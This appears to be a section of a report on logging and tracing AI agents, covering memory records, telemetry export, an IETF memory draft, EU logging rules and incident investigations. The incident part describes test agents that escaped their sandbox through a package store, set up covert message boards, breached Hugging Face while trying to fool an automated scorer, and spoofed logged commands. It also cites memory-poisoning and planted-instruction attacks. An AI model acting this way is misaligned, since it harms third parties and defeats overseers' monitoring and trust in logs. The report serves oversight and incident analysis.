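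### Memory operations as spans

The version of the conventions from before the move lists eight operations, none of them for memory. According to Wang's TrueFoundry article, the current version includes memory operations. *Memory*, documentation from Latitude, a company that sells monitoring for agents, lists seven. Five apply to records (create, update, create-or-update, delete and search) and two apply to whole stores (create and delete).

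Latitude turns these spans into a history of each memory record. It saves the record's full new text at every write, and users can compare two versions or open the session that made a change. The history also shows searches, with the query and the user. An investigator who opened the entry "This vendor is approved for regulated data" could open the March session that wrote it and see which later searches returned it. This connects the trace that wrote the memory to the trace that retrieved it, which OpenTelemetry leaves developers to do themselves with optional span links.

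Latitude builds the history from the spans that the harness reports, not from the memory store itself. If the harness omits the text of a write, the history still records the change but marks it "Content not captured". Latitude treats a deletion without a record identifier as deletion of the whole store. If a developer forgot to include the identifier, the history could show all entries as deleted while the agent kept using them.

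None of the six fields that Latitude lists records a memory's source, its authority or a write gate's decision. The link to the March session helps identify the source only if that session's trace includes the vendor's page. Latitude processes memory operations after a trace completes, so it can expose a bad write but can't stop one. The agent product has to provide any confirmation before a write, as Hermes does with an approval step that users can switch on for skills.

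The record also depends on how an agent reads its memory. When the model searches memory, as in OpenClaw, the harness can emit a search span with the results. Claude Code and Hermes load memory without a search, so the harness would need to emit a span for the loading. Otherwise, an entry included in every prompt could appear in the record as never read.

It is also unclear what Latitude records when a write is rejected, because its documentation doesn't explain how it handles failed writes. In its Python example, the program attaches the proposed text to the span before it calls the memory store. If a gate inside the store then refused the write, the span could still carry the text. That text might give an investigator useful evidence of the refusal, or it might enter the history as a version that was never stored. The documentation also doesn't explain how to erase earlier text from the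 history after someone deletes a record, which matters if the record named a patient.

### What agent products export

Several agent products can send their records to an outside monitoring system. The details for the four open-source agents in the table come from AAIF, which offers them as illustrations, not a full survey.

| Product | What it can export | How an operator gets it |
|---|---|---|
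| Claude Code | Metrics and events, with traces in beta | Setting an environment variable |
| Cowork, an agent in the Claude desktop app | Events for prompts, API requests, tool use and errors | An administrator's setting, on Team and Enterprise plans |
| OpenHands | A tree of conversation, run and step, with model and tool calls beneath each step | Built into its developer kit |
| Goose | Model calls, tool calls and token counts | Export to a separate viewer |
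| OpenClaw | Model calls, tool calls, assembly of the context, and tool loops | An official plugin |
| Hermes | Mainly a transcript | An optional plugin for a monitoring service |

Claude Code's exported records are separate from the session transcripts it keeps on the user's disk. Anthropic's *Monitoring* says the export lets an organization track usage, costs and tool activity across its users. The organization chooses which system receives the records, and that system's settings determine how long they are kept and who can read them. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Cowork describes a similar arrangement that administrators configure.

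Further settings determine what text Claude Code exports, according to Panther, which makes security monitoring software. One adds the text of users' prompts, which Claude Code otherwise redacts. Another adds detailed tool parameters, and a third writes complete requests and responses to files in a chosen folder.

For the hospital, the first switch would preserve the employee's request for storage, and the second should preserve the order's arguments. The hospital would probably need the third, because the stored claim about regulated data reached the model as part of the assembled prompt. The third switch also produces the most sensitive files.

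An administrator can distribute Claude Code's telemetry settings to employees' machines. If employees set the variables themselves, they can leave telemetry off. A missing record doesn't prove that someone did so, because the export can also fail. The monitoring system alone can't distinguish a failed export from an idle agent. Anthropic advises operators who receive no events to start Claude Code with a debug log and check it for exporter errors.

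Developers who build agents on Anthropic's Agent SDK get much the same instrumentation. According to Anthropic's documentation, the SDK runs Claude Code as a separate process, which records a span around each model request and tool execution. A purchasing assistant built this way would record the order call automatically, but the hospital would have to add a span for a rule in its own code that approved the vendor.

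OpenClaw's span for assembling the context is unusual and potentially valuable because memory enters the prompt at this step. AAIF doesn't report whether the span identifies individual memory entries. It does report that a stored OpenHands session contains each action and observation, so a developer can replay the session for debugging. However, stepping through stored events doesn't test whether a memory entry affected what the agent did.

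Some companies record agent activity at a gateway between their agents and the model provider. Wang describes TrueFoundry's gateway, which can remove inputs and outputs from the exported spans while keeping token counts, latency and the model's name. Wang also acknowledges that a gateway misses planning, retrieval and tool calls that happen inside the application. If an agent wrote its memory to a local file, the gateway would not record the write.

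### Following a call into a tool

A tool call often continues in someone else's program, which may start a new trace. The July 28, 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol addresses this by standardizing the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers. According to AAIF, a trace can now follow a call from the agent through the tool server to whatever that server calls next, if each program supports the fields. The new version also deprecates the protocol's own logging feature and directs developers to OpenTelemetry, though existing logging will work for at least another year.

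For the hospital, this could connect the assistant's order call to the ordering system's record of the order, but it wouldn't connect the April session to the March one.

One of the fixed fields, called *baggage*, carries extra information with the trace. A developer could use it to carry the delegation identifier that Mishra and Sharad found missing from ordinary logs. The gateway they propose would have to set or check the value. AAIF warns that baggage travels further than people expect and should never contain prompts or secrets.

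### A proposed format for memory

In *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems*, Infantado and Leroux (2026) propose much more detailed records for memory. Their July document is an Internet-Draft, the format for submitting proposals to the IETF. It is an individual proposal, not an IETF standard, and expires in January 2027 unless they update it.

The draft treats every change to a memory as a new, immutable version. Each version must name the actor responsible and include provenance, such as the source, the evidence and any earlier version it came from. The system must also add an entry to an append-only ledger, and the change must fail if the system can't save both the version and the entry. The history would therefore still show an overwritten vendor claim and who changed it.

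Each version also has four separate states:

- *Lifecycle* shows how far the memory has progressed, from scratch work through "candidate" to "active" and eventually "archived".
- *Validation* is unverified, corroborated, disputed or rejected.
- *Availability* shows whether the content is still there or someone has redacted or deleted it.
- *Retention* shows whether the memory has expired, awaits deletion or is under a legal hold.

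By default, a search returns only memories that are active, corroborated, available and retained. If the assistant had stored the vendor's claim in March as an unverified candidate, an ordinary search in April would not have returned it. The purchasing office could later mark the claim as corroborated or rejected. A corroborated memory has supporting evidence or an authorized review behind it, but Infantado and Leroux state that this doesn't guarantee it is true.

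These states could support a good write gate, but the draft doesn't require one. The operation that creates a memory takes the memory's lifecycle and validation states as inputs, and no rule requires new memories to start as unverified candidates. The limits on moving between states apply only after the memory is created. The assistant could therefore store the vendor's claim as active and corroborated from the start, unless the hospital's own policy forbade it.

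The passage on memory poisoning recommends that systems keep unreviewed content out of trusted memory, but its lowercase "should" creates no requirement under the draft's own rules. The simplest version of the format, meant for prototypes and single developers, omits the candidate state. The draft also doesn't require provenance to be signed, so a harness could attribute the vendor's claim to the user and still produce a valid record.

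Whether a refused write must be recorded depends on when the gate refuses it. If the gate stores a candidate and then marks it as rejected, the ledger must contain both steps. If it refuses the request before creating anything, the system may record the denial but doesn't have to.

The draft has a similar gap in recording what led to a decision. A system may link a decision to the tool result that informed it, but doesn't have to. If it does, the link can have its own provenance, which could show whether the harness or the agent asserted it. Reads also need no ledger entry unless local policy requires one. The hospital's system could therefore follow the draft completely and show exactly how the claim entered memory in March, yet have no record of it being read in April.

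Two optional parts would help an investigator more. The first creates a separate record when one agent passes permission to another, and every action under that permission must cite the record. The second lets a developer freeze a snapshot of memory at a fixed point in the ledger and set the clock and random seed for a test. The snapshot would restore the memory that the April session used, which a fair replay needs. The model could still answer differently with the same seed, which OpenTelemetry's conventions describe as making the same result only "more likely".

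Deletion leaves a *tombstone*, a final version with no content and only the details that policy allows. Copies may survive in backups, which don't have to change immediately. The draft also recommends but doesn't require removing embeddings computed from the deleted text, which it warns can reveal something about that text. A hospital that deleted a patient's details would have to check the search index as well as the memory store.

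### The European Union's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires *high-risk* systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include those that screen job applicants and those that serve as safety components in regulated products. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after release, and oversee its operation.

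Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 report *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

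Article 12 specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. A memory write could be one of them if a false entry might create a risk. The article doesn't require a record of what each event depended on, so a provider could probably comply with a list of events that doesn't show what caused them.

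The hospital's purchasing assistant would probably fall outside these duties, because buying supplies isn't one of the listed high-risk uses. Even for a system they cover, the minimum period is too short for tracing memories. The hospital could delete the log of a March session in September, while an entry from that session might stay in memory for years. A more useful rule would keep a session's record for as long as any memory it produced remains in use.

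## Incident reports: what investigators could reconstruct

Keeping a record for long enough helps only if someone reads it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's systems had recorded most of what the agents did, and its staff had seen several warning signs beforehand. Investigators later reconstructed the events in detail but were much less certain why the agents had acted as they did. They also found that a small part of the record was false.

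### Two halves of one record

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they all installed software from the same internal package store, Artifactory, and found ways to leave each other messages there and reach the internet through it. Between July 11 and July 13, they compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems.

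Hugging Face saw the effects first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. The company recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs the agents had left on a code sandbox, according to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the link blog skybrian-links' excerpt from the company's own account. Hugging Face read the logs with an open-weight model on its own hardware because the safeguards on other providers' models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains. Although the logs showed what the intruder did, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they did not reveal which model was behind it.

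When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to ask, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data, it didn't know that it held the other half of the record. Three days later, while investigating a separate alert, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. The two companies' logs shared no trace identifier and could be connected only because the stolen credentials and the server name happened to appear in both.

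### Warnings that people had already read

The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes what its staff knew before the breach.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | No response reported |
| June 27 | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
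| July 5 | After an outage, signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory | Took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity tied to Artifactory | Stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The June entry matters most because it shows that the responders had a correct description of the problem two weeks before the breach. Yet in early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. Better logging wouldn't have fixed this, because someone had already read the information but it didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that OpenAI both missed signs and failed to act on them.

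OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the reasoning was already in the transcripts and earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal coding work. But OpenAI doesn't give the system's false alarm rate, and a page is useful only if it leads to a decision. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and this new rule may therefore matter more than the monitoring system.

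### What outsiders were allowed to see

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the only detailed outside account of the agents' behavior. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine researchers. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI did not pay them but provided about $400,000 worth of free model use.

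OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the report paraphrases many others. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

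The agreed questions left out how training had produced the behavior and whether OpenAI's fixes would work. METR had proposed that independent investigators examine both and accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

Their evidence was a copy of the main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files, and a growing set of transcripts.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | Sampled messages traced to a transcript |
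|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | By searching for signs of the intrusion | Not tested |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | As before | 3 of 15 messages about the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 in all | By searching for agents that had touched the board | 99 of 100 messages of all kinds |

The last column covers a test of completeness, in which the investigators drew random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. In August OpenAI repeated the second test on a larger sample and estimated that the first 285 transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied the rest. Dai and colleagues' ledger also uses a second record to expose gaps in the first. Sampling messages can't reveal an agent that took part without posting.

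The final set of transcripts still lacked a time for each action, which ordinary spans would have recorded. The investigators had to estimate the times from points where a transcript showed the time, for example because an agent had run a command that prints the date. When they tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

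Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. It missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have caught one.

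### Why the agents did it

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. But Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

To test this, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought around the time they joined the attack. It listed information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason for 97 agents, and solutions or other agents' transcripts as a reason for 89. When the model had to pick one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

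The sequence of events is better evidence for their interpretation than the labels are. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal flags. They held back from using this method because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without solving the task. Many also thought their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal. OpenAI's figures fit this account, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 (of 898) that no model had ever solved.

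The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would reject calculated flags. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. A log of tool calls alone would have shown that they had the answer and attacked another company instead of submitting it, but it would not have shown why. Their chains of thought and messages recorded the mistaken belief that explains the attack.

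An agent's stated reasoning can omit what actually drove its decision, so the next step would be to replay the incident, perhaps telling the agents at the start that nobody will check their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it also removed the best means of testing explanations for the agents' behavior.

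In related preliminary tests, OpenAI ran an unnamed model on ExploitGym tasks and found that its tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with a production harness and system prompt. This suggests that the setup made a large difference, but it doesn't help decide between the two motives.

### Actions missing from the log

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents made the record show one command while a different one ran. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials like this one, but they can't rule out subtler cases. However, the steps an agent took to set up the trick are visible in its transcript.

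OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with altered output in the transcripts it gave the investigators. OpenAI may mean that no agent edited a log after it was written, which would agree with what the investigators found. In that case, the log accurately recorded false output from the tool system. A hash chain would not have exposed the substitution, but a separate record of which commands ran, stored where the agents could not access it, could have.

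The investigators learned of the successful substitutions only on their third visit. Their first search for deception had missed them.

Other actions were lost from the record without any tampering. When an agent's container (its isolated working environment) reset, recent activity was erased from both the transcript and the agent's own context, but messages it had already posted stayed on the board. One agent reasoned about finding messages it didn't remember sending. By one estimate from Wijk and colleagues, resets removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. These resets are a real example of the incomplete rollback that Shah and Kathrotia warn about.

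Commercial audit logs can have simpler gaps. In *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* (2025), the security researcher Zack Korman reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarize a file without the audit log recording the access if the user asked it not to link to the file. Microsoft has since fixed the fault, but an organization that relied on the log before then can't tell which reads are missing.

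### Memory outside the memory store

The message board also served as an unintended long-term memory. OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. A write gate on the agents' official memory would not have checked these writes, because each one was a request to a package store.

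After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages as a kind of source label. By the end of July 13, they had sent 429 signed messages under 19 keys. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same key, but only an agent's first claim to a key tied that key to the agent. Wijk and colleagues also found an agent that seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

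Most reports of memory poisoning in ordinary products are demonstrations. In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a document could plant false entries in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini when an everyday reply from the user triggered the write. The same year, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a web page to insert instructions into an Amazon Bedrock agent's memory through its session summary. Both attacks worked on real products, but the researchers ran them on their own test setups, so neither case shows that anyone else had done it.

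In 2026, Microsoft's Defender researchers reported that companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, telling the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. This is very close to the hospital's problem with its vendor, except that these companies did it on purpose. Microsoft could observe the links, which prove an attempt, but only the assistant's memory and later sessions could show whether it stored the instruction and gave anyone different advice because of it.

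### Months before anyone noticed

Two other cases from 2026 involved longer delays. OpenAI agents gained access to a Medicare portal on June 18. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on September 10. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

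In both cases someone could still date the events months later, so some record of them had survived. The more likely explanation for the delay is that nobody had read the record or recognized what it showed. The dates don't show whose record it was or whether it was complete.

The Medicare delay had two parts. OpenAI didn't know about the access for at least six weeks, and reviewing the logs earlier might have shortened that period. It then knew for at least ten more days without telling the government. Better logging would not have shortened this second period, which depended on people deciding what to report and when.

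### How many incidents go unseen

These reports can't show how often such incidents happen. They cover only incidents that someone noticed and chose to disclose, and they don't give the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. The number of incidents found also depends on how hard a company looks. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed millions of old runs and found that agents had, in rare cases, already been using improvised channels during training. Without the breach, those records might never have been examined.

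An incident that leaves no log entry may still have an effect, but the effect can look like something else. The July 4 outage first looked like a server failure caused by heavy use. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded actions and still didn't know whose agents it was dealing with. If a single agent had used one leaked credential, copied one file and stopped, there would have been no outage or burst of activity to investigate, and Hugging Face's logs would probably have shown a customer downloading a file.
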